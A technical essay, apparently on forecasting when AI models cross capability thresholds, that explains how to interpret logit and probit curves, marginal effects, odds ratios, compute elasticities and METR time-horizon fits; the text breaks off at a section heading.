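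Their main example is a probit of votes for George W. Bush or John Kerry in the 2004 presidential election. The average case was a white 48-year-old woman with moderate views and no party, among other characteristics, and nobody in the survey matched her on all of them. The model gave her a 60% chance of voting for Bush. The average probability over the real respondents was 51%, which was also Bush's share of the popular vote. The two methods disagreed more about effects. Changing the opinion of the economy from "the same" to "somewhat worse" lowered the average case's probability by 17 points, but lowered the real respondents' probabilities by an average of only 4 points.

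In Hanmer and Kalkan's simulations, leaving out an input that was unrelated to the others typically changed the effect at the mean by between a tenth and a third, but hardly changed the average over observed cases. The average mostly lost this advantage when inputs were correlated. With a correlation of 0.8 between two inputs, leaving out the stronger one raised the estimated average effect of the weaker from 0.10 to 0.27. Compute and data usually rise together, so a forecaster who left one out would get a biased estimate of the other's effect, even when averaging over real models.

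In Hanmer and Kalkan's simulations, the effect at the mean was nearly twice the average effect, but in the invented sample of five models it is about half. Which effect is larger depends on where the average case falls on the curve. They also found a smaller effect at the mean than on average when they changed the simulation's intercept, so a forecaster cannot treat either summary as the cautious choice.

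Hanmer and Kalkan's argument is strongest for questions about a whole industry, such as how many more models would pass if every developer had more compute. It is weaker for a developer planning one model. They accept focusing on a single known case when there is a good reason to, and a training run the developer is about to start is such a case. The developer should calculate the effect at that run's compute.

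Stata's *margins* command averages the marginal effect over the observed cases by default, but has an option to compute it at the means instead. Two analysts using the same data and program could therefore report 19 points and 10 points for the five invented models. Readers can't tell which method was used if a report gives only "the marginal effect".

An average can also hide most of the variation. In a guide for the University of Virginia Library, Clay Ford (2021) works through a logit fitted to health data on 10,335 people. The predicted risk of diabetes was four percentage points higher on average for Black people than for other people of the same age and sex, but the gap was under one point at age 20 and nearly nine points at age 70. Ford recommends reporting effects at several representative values. Marginal effects vary far more in the invented sample, where the largest is 270 times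 the smallest.

Curran, Meyer and Wu (2026), in *Misleading Estimates from Nonlinear Models with a Binary Outcome*, warn that an average marginal effect can mislead when it includes observations from a group that the question is not about. A common example is a study that compares how outcomes changed in a group affected by a policy and in an unaffected group. The researcher needs both groups to fit the model but wants the effect for only one of them. They recommend recalculating the average over the relevant subsample, which gave unbiased results in their simulations. When they re-examined results from several published papers, they found statistically significant differences between the reported and recalculated averages.

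Forecasters of AI capabilities have a similar problem because they often add small models to estimate the slope more precisely. If a forecaster added five more models with 10^24 FLOP to the invented sample, the average marginal effect would fall from 19 points to 10, although the curve would stay the same. For a question about frontier models, the forecaster could fit the curve to all ten models and average the marginal effect over only the two largest, which gives 45 points.

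In *Linear or logistic regression with binary outcomes*, the statistician Andrew Gelman suggests a rough check, which is to compare the average effect from a logistic regression with the slope of an ordinary straight-line regression. If the two differ appreciably, the researcher should look more closely at the data, because the result may depend on the choice of regression model. For the five invented models, a straight line through the probabilities rises by 27 percentage points per order of magnitude, compared with an average marginal effect of 19. Gelman adds that the choice of curve matters most for predictions about individual cases, so it is especially important when forecasting for a single planned model.

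### Common misreadings

The invented curve's slope of 3 means that the log-odds rise by 3 for each tenfold increase in compute. A reader could mistake this for a rise of three percentage points in probability. A quick check might miss this mistake, because the marginal effect at 10^25 FLOP is 3.3 points per order of magnitude. But a tenfold increase from 10^25 FLOP adds 17 points, and the next one adds 64. The coefficient also depends on the unit, so the same curve has a slope of 3 per order of magnitude, 0.90 per doubling and 1.3 per unit of the natural logarithm.

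The coefficient also depends on the spread, s, in the latent-ability formula. Halving the spread would double the slope to 6, even though compute raised ability by as much as before. Breen, Karlson and Holm (2018) review 30 years of work on problems like these in *Interpreting and Understanding Logits, Probits, and Other Nonlinear Probability Models*, and say that textbooks largely overlook this work.

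**Reading an odds ratio as "times as likely".** An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds grow when an input rises by one unit. For a logit it is exp(b), about 20 per order of magnitude on the invented curve. A risk ratio is the probability after the rise divided by the probability before it, which is what most people mean by "times as likely".

| Increase in compute (FLOP) | Change in probability | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
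|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 1.1% to 18% | 17 points | 17 | 20 |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 18% to 82% | 64 points | 4.5 | 20 |
| 10^27 to 10^28 | 82% to 99% | 17 points | 1.2 | 20 |

Given the starting probability, p, and the odds ratio, OR, a reader can recover the risk ratio:

risk ratio = OR/(1 − p + p·OR)

The denominator is close to 1 when p is very small, so the two ratios nearly agree for rare events. Otherwise the odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* warns that it therefore always overstates the effect if readers take it for a risk ratio. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* describes a trial of subsidies for rapid malaria tests in which 51% of people with a fever took a malaria test without the subsidy and 73.8% did with it. The subsidy made testing 1.45 times as likely, but the odds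 ratio was 2.7.

Risk ratios can mislead too. *What’s the Risk* points out that a risk ratio of 2 could describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 45% to 90%. In the invented table, the increase with the largest risk ratio adds 17 percentage points, while another with a risk ratio of only 4.5 adds 64.

An average marginal effect can give poor forecasts outside the sample. Suppose the largest of the five invented models does not exist yet, and the other four have an average marginal effect of 13 points per order of magnitude. A forecaster who added 13 points to the 18% at 10^26 FLOP would predict a 31% chance of passing at 10^27, but the curve gives 82%. The average is low because three of the four models are on the flat part of the curve, whereas going from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP crosses the steep part. Once the largest model has been trained and included, the average rises to 19 points, and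 adding that to 82% gives an impossible 101% at 10^28 FLOP.

Hanmer and Kalkan caution against reporting the effect of moving an input from its minimum to its maximum when very few real cases are at either end. They suggest examining smaller, more realistic changes. A forecaster may not be able to do this, because the planned model is often larger than any in the sample. In that case the forecaster should calculate the discrete change from the curve and state that it is an extrapolation.

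### The case for odds ratios

Odds ratios have advantages despite these misreadings. On a logit curve, one odds ratio describes the effect of compute at every starting point, while the marginal effect varies with the starting point. Applying an odds ratio also never gives an impossible probability, such as the 101% in the example above.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides figures that allow a comparison of the three measures. It estimates how often the company's AI agents succeeded on research tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a person would need. The figures are task success rates, not probabilities of passing a threshold.

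| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 points | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 points | 2.7 | 3.6 |

None of the ratios is the same for both groups of tasks. Applying the improvement on the shorter tasks to the longer ones would have predicted 30% using the odds ratio, 26% using the risk ratio and 36% using the difference in points. The difference came closest to the actual 35%, but it would fail for tasks at which agents already do well. OpenAI puts their success at monitoring training runs at 79%, and adding 23 points would give 102%, while an odds ratio of 2.9 would give about 92%.

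Doctors have debated a similar question about treatments. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, note that doctors generally assume a constant risk ratio, which implies that patients at the highest risk benefit most. Under a constant odds ratio, patients at moderate risk benefit most. Wang and colleagues derived a curve with this second pattern from logistic and related models, but presented it as a hypothesis for others to test. If the odds ratio for compute is constant, a given multiple of compute adds the most percentage points for models with a middling chance of passing. If real data did not follow a logit curve, a single odds ratio would be as misleading as a single marginal effect.

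The strongest practical argument for odds ratios is that they don't change when a sample includes too large a share of the models that passed. Suppose 1,000 models were trained with 10^25 FLOP and 1,000 with 10^26, and about 11 and 182 of them passed, respectively. Because passes are rare, a forecaster keeps every model that passed but only a tenth of those that failed. In the reduced sample, the pass rates are 10% and 69%, so the risk ratio is 6.9 instead of 17. The odds are ten times too high at both compute levels, so their ratio is still 20. Medical researchers who recruit patients and healthy people in fixed proportions report odds ratios for this reason.

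A logit fitted to the reduced sample would have the correct slope but a midpoint almost six times too low. Its probabilities and marginal effects at each level of compute would therefore be wrong. The forecaster could fix them by correcting the intercept, using only the true share of models that pass.

Statisticians also like the odds ratio's mathematical properties. *What every urologist should know about surgical trials Part II* acknowledges this preference but says doctors find odds ratios very hard to understand. Hanmer and Kalkan object that an odds ratio alone doesn't show the starting probability, which readers need to judge whether an effect is large. A forecaster can mostly answer both objections by reporting the starting probability next to the odds ratio, since readers can then calculate the other measures.

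### The effect of compute through the time horizon

In METR's curve, P(success) = σ(β·(ln h − ln t)), compute affects the success rate only through the time horizon, h. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the effect of the horizon on the success rate by the effect of compute on the horizon:

dp/d(ln C) = β·η·p·(1 − p)

Here β is the slope of METR's curve and η is the horizon's elasticity to compute, the percentage by which the horizon rises when compute rises by 1%. The formula gives the effect per unit of ln C. Multiplying by 0.693 gives the effect per doubling of compute, and by 2.303 the effect per order of magnitude.

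If η is constant, the horizon follows a power law in compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites analyses that found such a relationship, although some of the results relied on filling in missing values from benchmark scores. It also cites a simple explanation. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and the AI model fails each one with probability ε. The model then has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.693/ε steps, which is 69 steps if ε is 1% and twice as many if ε is 0.5%. Since ε tends to fall as a power of compute, the horizon should rise as a power of compute.

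This explanation is too simple to account for the rest of METR's curve. Independent steps with equal error rates would produce a slope of about 1.4 at the 50% point, but the measured slopes are lower, probably because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty.

The chain rule's first step, from horizon to success rate, can be computed without a value for η. In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of 0.59. At the 50% point, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so doubling the horizon adds about 0.59 × 0.693 × 0.25, or 10 percentage points, to the success rate on tasks that take a person 12 hours. On one-hour tasks, the success rate rises from 81.2% to 86.7%. Doubling the horizon would take twice as much compute if η were 1, and four times as much if η were 0.5.

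The slope in this calculation is uncertain. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve. The new horizons imply a slope of at least 0.9, at which doubling the horizon would add about 16 points on 12-hour tasks instead of 10.

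The example is also near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and a doubling from 12 hours to 24 would end above that. Opus 4.6 is no longer a frontier model, and METR has published newer evidence on public models in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

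Doubling the time horizon may matter more at some horizons than at others. In METR's equation, difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the data determine the shape, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and was close to linear elsewhere. On their curve, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and therefore equal in METR's equation. In the chain rule, the gain from doubling the horizon has to be multiplied by the slope of difficulty against task length around that horizon, which is close to zero between 2 and 30 minutes.

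Nguyen and Fithian suggest that researchers who doubt what a horizon means could plot the AI models' estimated abilities instead. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons from the straight-line fit. A forecaster could therefore relate ability directly to compute and avoid the flat region.

Finally, the ten points are an average over many tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks near that length, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the AI models in Nguyen and Fithian's data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at one task had the same result every time, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. A gain of ten points on 12-hour tasks would therefore come mostly from some tasks changing from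 near-certain failure to near-certain success. If a capability threshold depends on one particular attack, the model's chance of success at that attack could rise by almost 100 points or by almost nothing.

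## Separating compute, data and algorithms

Developers have increased compute, gathered more data and improved their algorithms at the same time. The slope on compute in a curve fitted to models from several years therefore includes some of the gains from data and algorithms, which makes any marginal effect calculated from it ambiguous.

Suppose a forecaster fitted the invented curve, P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−3(x − 26.5))), to models released over several years. Suppose also that their developers progressed like the hypothetical one in Anthropic's policy, which each year triples its compute and gets three times as much out of each operation. Every tenfold increase in compute then came with a tenfold gain from algorithms, so compute and algorithms each account for half of the slope of 3. A developer that uses ten times as much compute with today's algorithms moves along a curve with a slope of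 1.5. If it starts from 10^26 FLOP, its model's probability of passing rises from 18% to 50%, rather than to the 82% on the fitted curve.

The 82% reflects the total effect of compute, including everything that usually improves alongside it. It suits a forecast about two years ahead, when a developer that triples its compute each year would reach 10^27 FLOP. The 50% reflects the effect of compute with those other improvements held fixed, so it suits a training run that starts now.

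### What to hold fixed

A forecaster can try to isolate the effect of compute by adding release date to the index as a stand-in for algorithms, but the coefficients on compute and release date are hard to tell apart because the two rise together. In a linear regression where their correlation is 0.95, the forecaster would need about ten times as many models to estimate the effect of compute as precisely as with uncorrelated inputs.

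Comparing models that share a training recipe works better. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer. Within families that had a consistent recipe, a general measure of ability rose in a nearly straight line with log compute (R² above 0.9). The families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability. Fitting a separate line for each family therefore estimates the effect of compute with the recipe held fixed, while one line through all the models would mix that effect with differences between recipes.

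Even within a model family, a developer can increase compute in several ways. Compute, C, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so ten times as much compute could mean ten times the parameters, ten times the tokens, or about 3.2 times as much of each. A forecaster therefore cannot put the logarithms of C, N and D in one index, because any two of them determine the third. If the index contains log C and log N, the coefficient on log C measures the effect of training a model of the same size on more tokens. If it contains log C and log D, the coefficient measures the effect of training a larger model on the same number of tokens.

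The balance between parameters and tokens matters because each has diminishing returns. In the equation for pretraining loss, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, adding parameters reduces only the middle term. If the last two terms of a hypothetical model were 0.10 each and both exponents were 0.3, doubling the parameters would reduce the middle term to about 0.081 and leave the last term at 0.10.

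| Increase in compute | Loss above the floor E, if parameters and tokens grow equally | Loss above the floor E, if only parameters grow | Balanced increase that would match growing only parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.200 | – |
| 10 times | 0.142 | 0.150 | 6.8 times |
| 100 times | 0.100 | 0.125 | 23 times |
| 1,000 times | 0.071 | 0.113 | 46 times |

With a fixed set of training tokens, the loss always stays at least 0.10 above the floor. A forecaster who plotted ability against compute for such a model family would see the gains level off, and might wrongly conclude that compute itself had stopped helping.

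### Compute growth and the time horizon

A held-fixed effect leaves out an indirect benefit of compute, which is that developers use it to run experiments that lead to better algorithms. A shortage of compute, or a legal limit on it, could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model that includes both effects and used it to predict METR's 50% time horizon, h. The model has two equations:

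h = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−δ)·E^λ

C is training compute, and A is the gain from better algorithms, so A·C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation, which comes from the economics of innovation, describes how fast algorithms improve. E is the compute that a developer uses for experiments, λ determines how much extra experimental compute speeds up progress, and δ determines how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

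Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−δ)·E^λ. For that rate to stay constant, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^δ, which happens when A grows λ/δ times as fast as E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress approaches this steady rate quickly, with a half-life on the order of months, because compute is growing so fast. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, then:

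growth rate of h = η·(1 + λ/δ)·(growth rate of compute)

η is the horizon's elasticity to training compute, as in the previous section. METR's horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a roughly steady rate. If both growth rates are constant and λ/δ does not change, η must be constant too, so the horizon follows a power law in effective compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the horizon.

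The conclusion depends on several assumptions, the most contestable being that research labour, human or AI, does not limit algorithmic progress. The compute figures are also rough. The researchers took OpenAI's spending from its tax filings and from estimates by the research group Epoch AI, then converted dollars to FLOP by guessing which chips the company used, how heavily it used them and what it paid. The steady trends also do not determine η, because they depend only on the product η·(1 + λ/δ).

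To estimate η, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family have nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so log horizon should rise linearly with log compute, with the same slope in both families. The researchers tested the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores.

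Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation in the 30 data points. The horizon levelled off somewhat for the largest models, as in the invented loss table. Meta trained versions of Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, so only the number of parameters grew. When the researchers replaced raw compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, the share explained rose to 94.9%.

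The estimated elasticity was 0.454, so with algorithms held fixed, ten times as much training compute would multiply the horizon by about 2.8, and doubling the horizon would take about 4.6 times as much compute. The total effect is larger. With the estimate of 0.95 for λ/δ at OpenAI that the paper uses, ten times as much compute for both training and experiments would multiply the horizon by about 7.7 once algorithms had caught up. For Claude Opus 4.6 on 12-hour tasks, the example in the previous section, doubling training compute would add about 5 percentage points to the success rate with algorithms held fixed, and about 9 points with the indirect benefit included.

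The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. A version in which the elasticity falls as compute rises explained 97.2% of the variation, although a more flexible curve will always fit at least as well as a simpler one. The researchers also used the elasticity to estimate how fast algorithms had improved. Their best estimate was 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. The elasticity is therefore a useful starting value for a forecast, but the forecast should also be run with higher and lower values.

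### Forecasting a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In this scenario, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. The model predicts that the 50% horizon will reach one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than on the old trend.

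Milestones that require higher reliability or longer horizons are delayed more because models reach them later, so more of the progress happens at the slower rate. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone expected in 2029 on the old trend arrives in 2030, one year late, and one expected in 2032 arrives in 2036, four years late. Delays are longer still if the elasticity falls as compute rises. In that version of the forecast, a 50% horizon of one week arrives seven years late instead of two.

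These forecasts exclude a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms so effectively that progress speeds up without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model is accurate only until such a process begins. Evidence from 2026 makes the exclusion harder to defend. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks in seven months, and Anthropic expects its future models to speed up AI research enough to meet the company's threshold. AI systems can evidently do some of the work of researchers, but how much this speeds up algorithmic progress depends on whether researchers are short of labour or of compute for experiments.

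An appendix to the paper adds labour to the equation for algorithmic progress, with a weight of about 0.67, compared with 0.33 for experimental compute. A rough calculation with this equation suggests that human labour hardly changes the result. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If AI agents made the effective amount of research labour grow tenfold a year while compute grew fourfold, the horizon would, by the same formula, grow about 4.4-fold a year, up from 2.6-fold with human staff alone. Halving the growth of compute would then cut the horizon's growth by only about 28%.

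On these numbers, a limit on training compute would cause shorter delays than the paper's main model suggests. But AI agents also run on compute, so a compute slowdown would reduce the amount of AI labour too, which the 28% figure leaves out. The formula also assumes that plentiful labour can partly make up for scarce experiments. A forecaster can track the ratio of the horizon's growth to compute growth. If the horizon starts growing faster while compute grows at its old rate, a ratio estimated from 2018–2025 is out of date.

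### Interactions between compute and data

Data can also improve in quality, which C ≈ 6ND does not measure. If better data is worth half an order of magnitude of compute on the invented curve, it adds 1.5 to the log-odds of every model, because the index has no interaction term multiplying data quality by compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Probability with ordinary data | Probability with better data | Gain from better data |
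|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1.1% | 4.7% | 4 points |
| 10^26 | 18.2% | 50.0% | 32 points |
| 10^27 | 81.8% | 95.3% | 14 points |

Better data multiplies the odds by about 4.5 in every row. The gain in percentage points rises up to 10^26 FLOP and then falls, but only because of the shape of the curve. This pattern is not evidence that better data and more compute reinforce each other up to that point and then begin to replace each other.

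Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, drew economists' attention to this problem. The interaction effect on the probability is the amount by which the effect of one input changes when the other rises. In a logit with slopes b₁ and b₂ and no interaction term, it is:

b₁·b₂·p·(1 − p)·(1 − 2p)

This effect is positive when p is below 50%, zero at 50% and negative above it. An interaction term with coefficient b₁₂ adds b₁₂·p·(1 − p) to the formula and changes the two slopes, so the effect can differ in sign from b₁₂. For example, if better data adds 1.5 to the log-odds at 10^26 FLOP and 2 at 10^27, b₁₂ is positive, but the gain in probability still falls from 32 points to 15. Standard software tests whether b₁₂ differs from zero, which does not establish whether the interaction effect on the probability does.

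The mistake was widespread. *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* (Norton, Wang and Ai) cites a review of 13 economics journals that found 72 articles published between 1980 and 2000 with interaction terms in such models. None interpreted the coefficient correctly. The paper provides a command for the statistics program Stata that calculates the interaction effect separately for each observation.

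Critics accept the mathematics but question whether researchers should always want the effect on the probability. Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, distinguishes mechanical interactions, which arise because a probability cannot exceed 100%, from conceptual ones, in which one input changes how another works. He uses the example of a study testing whether texting parents about missed homework helps strong students less than weak ones. If the study is meant to predict who will get an A, the mechanical interaction should be counted, because students who would get an A anyway cannot gain. The interaction coefficient in the index is the better measure if grades are only a proxy for how involved students are in the class.

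Buis (2010) makes a similar case for odds ratios in *Stata tip 87*, using data on American women's jobs. A college degree raised the odds of having a high-status job from 0.32 to 0.79 for white women and from 0.14 to 0.49 for black women. The increase in odds was larger for white women (0.47 compared with 0.36), but the odds ratio was larger for black women (about 3.6 compared with 2.5), although the difference between the ratios was not statistically significant. Buis considers both comparisons accurate and recommends choosing between them according to the question being asked.

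Averaging interaction effects can also hide how they vary. In the invented table, the gain from better data rises by 28 points between the first two rows and falls by 18 between the last two, so the average change is a rise of 5 points, which describes neither step. According to Simonsohn, the econometrician William Greene raised this objection and suggested plotting the effect for every value instead. The methods that *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models* (Greene, 2010) recommends for examining the effects do not involve statistical tests.

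Whether two changes interact depends on the model. Grossmann (2025), in *The Problem with Interactions*, imagines an experiment with a 60% success rate when neither change is made, 80% with only the first and 30% with only the second. A linear model shows no interaction if the success rate with both is 50%, while a logit model shows none if it is 53%. With a large enough sample, any result would therefore count as an interaction in at least one of the two models.

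For capability thresholds, the choice between reporting a change in probability and an interaction in the index depends on the question. A developer that wants to know whether adding a new dataset to a planned training run would push the model over a threshold needs the change in probability at that run's level of compute. A researcher who wants to know whether good data increases the gain from each additional FLOP needs the interaction in the index or, preferably, in a continuous measure of ability.

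The same distinction affects forecasts of whether small developers will catch up with large ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* compares two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and cares about its success rate on tasks of that length. The other cares about the longest task an agent can finish reliably. As algorithms and chips improve, cheap models will approach the maximum success rate of 100% on the first engineer's tasks, and expensive models will lose their advantage. Expensive models stay ahead on the second engineer's measure, although both engineers are measuring the same ability.

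### Comparing slopes from different fits

A smaller probit slope for compute does not necessarily mean that compute matters less, because a probit coefficient is the effect of an input on ability divided by the spread, s. Suppose that one forecaster fits a probit for hacking and finds a slope of 1.27, while another fits one for biology and finds 1.65. Compute could still have the same effect on ability in both. On the invented ability scale, an order of magnitude of compute adds 10 points whatever the spread, but the slope is 1.65 when the spread is 0.605 orders of magnitude and 1.27 when it is 0.785. The spread might be larger for hacking because that sample includes models from more developers, or because its testers varied more in skill.

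*Correlations and Non-Linear Probability Models* (Breen, Holm and Karlson, 2014) derives this result for both the logit and the probit. Two slopes could differ because of the spread or because of the effect on ability, and we cannot tell which from pass-or-fail data.

Adding another input to the model can change the slope on compute, even if the sample stays the same and the new input is unrelated to compute. If a forecaster could record the differences between models and include them in the index, the invented spread would fall to 0.41, as in the earlier breakdown, and the slope on compute would rise from 1.65 to about 2.5. In a linear regression, adding an unrelated input leaves the other coefficients about the same. Karlson, Holm and Breen (2012), in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Same-sample Nested Models Using Logit and Probit*, warn that researchers therefore cannot interpret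 a change in the slope as they would in a linear model.

The sociologist Carina Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, measured the problem with simulated data. Two unrelated inputs affected the outcome, and the true coefficient of the first was 1. When Mood left out the second input, the estimate for the first fell to 0.95, 0.84 or 0.61, depending on whether the second had a weak, moderate or strong effect. Another simulated dataset shows which measures are affected:

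| Measure of the first input's effect | Second input left out | Second input included |
|---|---|---|
| Logit coefficient | 0.626 | 1.005 |
| Marginal effect at the mean | 15.7 points | 25.1 points |
| Average marginal effect | 14.3 points | 14.2 points |

Leaving out an input that is unrelated to the others hardly changes the average marginal effect, as in Hanmer and Kalkan's simulations, because the effect is averaged over the differences between models whether or not the forecaster has recorded them.

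*Logistic regression is not fucked*, a blog post replying to Mood and others, argues that shrinking coefficients are not always a problem. On this account, the warning about a hidden spread applies only if it makes sense to think of a continuous quantity behind the yes or no, the researcher cares more about that quantity than about the outcome, and there is only one yes-or-no measurement of it. Otherwise, a coefficient from a model that omits an input correctly describes cases where that input is unknown.

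A forecaster who wants only the probability that a planned model will pass can accept this reply, because outsiders usually do not know the quality of the model's data, and the flatter curve reflects that ignorance. The reply is weaker for someone comparing compute's effect on hacking with its effect on biology. That comparison is about ability, so the first two conditions hold. The third often does not, because testers usually give each model many tasks, and methods such as item response theory can use the results to estimate ability and its spread directly.

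When only pass-or-fail results exist, ratios of coefficients from the same fit are safer to compare than raw slopes, because dividing cancels the spread. In the invented example, better data adds 1.5 to the log-odds and an order of magnitude of compute adds 3, so the better data has the same effect as half an order of magnitude of compute, however wide the spread is. The midpoint is also a ratio of coefficients, so two forecasters can compare how much compute each threshold requires.

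Breen, Holm and Karlson suggest converting the coefficient into the correlation between the input and the latent ability. For a probit with one input, the formula is:

r = b·sd(x)/√(b²·var(x) + 1)

If log compute has a standard deviation of 1 in both samples, the slopes of 1.65 and 1.27 give correlations of 0.86 and 0.79, so compute explains about 73% and 62% of the variation in ability. The correlation is still lower in the sample with the wider spread, but it now clearly measures how much of the difference between models comes from compute. It is the wrong measure of how much ability another order of magnitude of compute would add. Breen and colleagues (2018) review the strengths and weaknesses of this and other proposed alternatives.

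When the index has several inputs, comparing the coefficients from two fits gives a rough check. If every coefficient is smaller in one fit by about the same factor, a wider spread is the likely reason. If only the coefficient on compute is smaller, compute may really matter less for that ability. Mood cautions that the check can fail, because the true effects of all the inputs could differ too.

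## Testing the fitted curve

The slopes, midpoints and elasticities in the earlier sections all come from fitted curves. Before relying on a curve, a forecaster should check whether it matches the results it was fitted to, whether another reasonable curve would give a different answer, and whether it predicts results left out of the fit.

METR and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, have published enough detail to show how this works. METR fits a logistic curve of success against human task length, and in March 2026 it published an analysis by Alexander Barry of how much its time horizons depended on modelling choices like this one. AISI estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes two new models that broke its trend. Neither curve includes compute, but the same checks apply to one that does.

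### Observed success against the curve

The simplest check is to group tasks by length and plot the share the AI model solved in each group over the curve. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a blog post by shash42, discusses such a plot for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, yet the model solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. There were only six tasks that take two to four hours, mostly hacking contests, and it solved none of them. Fitting those failures pulled the curve below the margin of error for tasks of 30 minutes to two hours.

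Failures on very easy tasks can distort a curve even more. Suppose a curve predicts 99.9% success on a task, and the AI model passes nine attempts and fails one. That exact sequence has about a 0.1% chance under this curve, but a 3.9% chance under a flatter curve that predicts 90% success. The fit therefore shifts strongly toward the flatter curve, even if that curve matches the longer tasks less well. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so there is little data at the long end to counteract the flattening. For a strong model, this makes the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short. This is why, in the earlier example, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 once METR removed its failures on short tasks. The same change made little difference to other models' 50% horizons, which were further from the length of the suite's longest tasks.

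METR had also been flattening its curves by mistake. Until 3 March 2026, its software fitted each curve with a penalty based on the square of the slope, a technique called regularisation, which pulled every slope towards zero. A flatter curve that still has to match a model's overall success rate crosses 50% at a different task length. The penalty therefore lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models, shortened those of weak ones, and generally shortened 80% horizons. METR corrected this by making the penalty 10,000 times weaker, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

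### Refitting with other curves

METR then refitted the results with eleven alternatives to its standard curve. Several reduce the influence of failures on easy tasks:

- A shared slope gives every AI model the same steepness, so a few odd failures cannot flatten one model's curve.
- A reliability ceiling multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995. Research on human reliability suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts.
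- A Cauchy curve approaches 100% much more slowly than a logistic one. If the two are equally steep in the middle, the Cauchy curve gives 94% where the logistic gives 99.9%.
- A least-squares fit minimises the squared gap between predicted and observed success. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% then counts four times as much as a failure where it predicts 50%, instead of ten times as much.

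METR also tried a Weibull curve, which comes from the study of survival times and treats failure at a task like a death. Other alternatives assume no formula, such as a rolling average of success over tasks within a factor of two in length.

For recent models, the reasonable alternatives shortened the 50% horizon by up to 35% and lengthened the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The estimates for Opus 4.6 were the most sensitive.

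The choice of curve matters most at the extremes. With its own slope of about 0.59, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. With the shared slope, which works out to about 0.84, the horizon is about 8.4 hours. Both curves give about a 70% chance of success on a three-hour task, but the 99% horizon is about 20 seconds with the model's own slope and two minutes with the shared slope. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because they would require many more very short tasks and because a few broken tasks could change them greatly.

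The fitted curve is just as uncertain for long tasks. A logistic and a Weibull curve can both have a 12-hour horizon and the same steepness there as the standard fit to Opus 4.6. But on a task a hundred times longer than the horizon, the logistic gives a 6% chance of success and the Weibull 0.7%. The suite has no tasks long enough to show which curve is right.

### Predicting tasks left out of the fit

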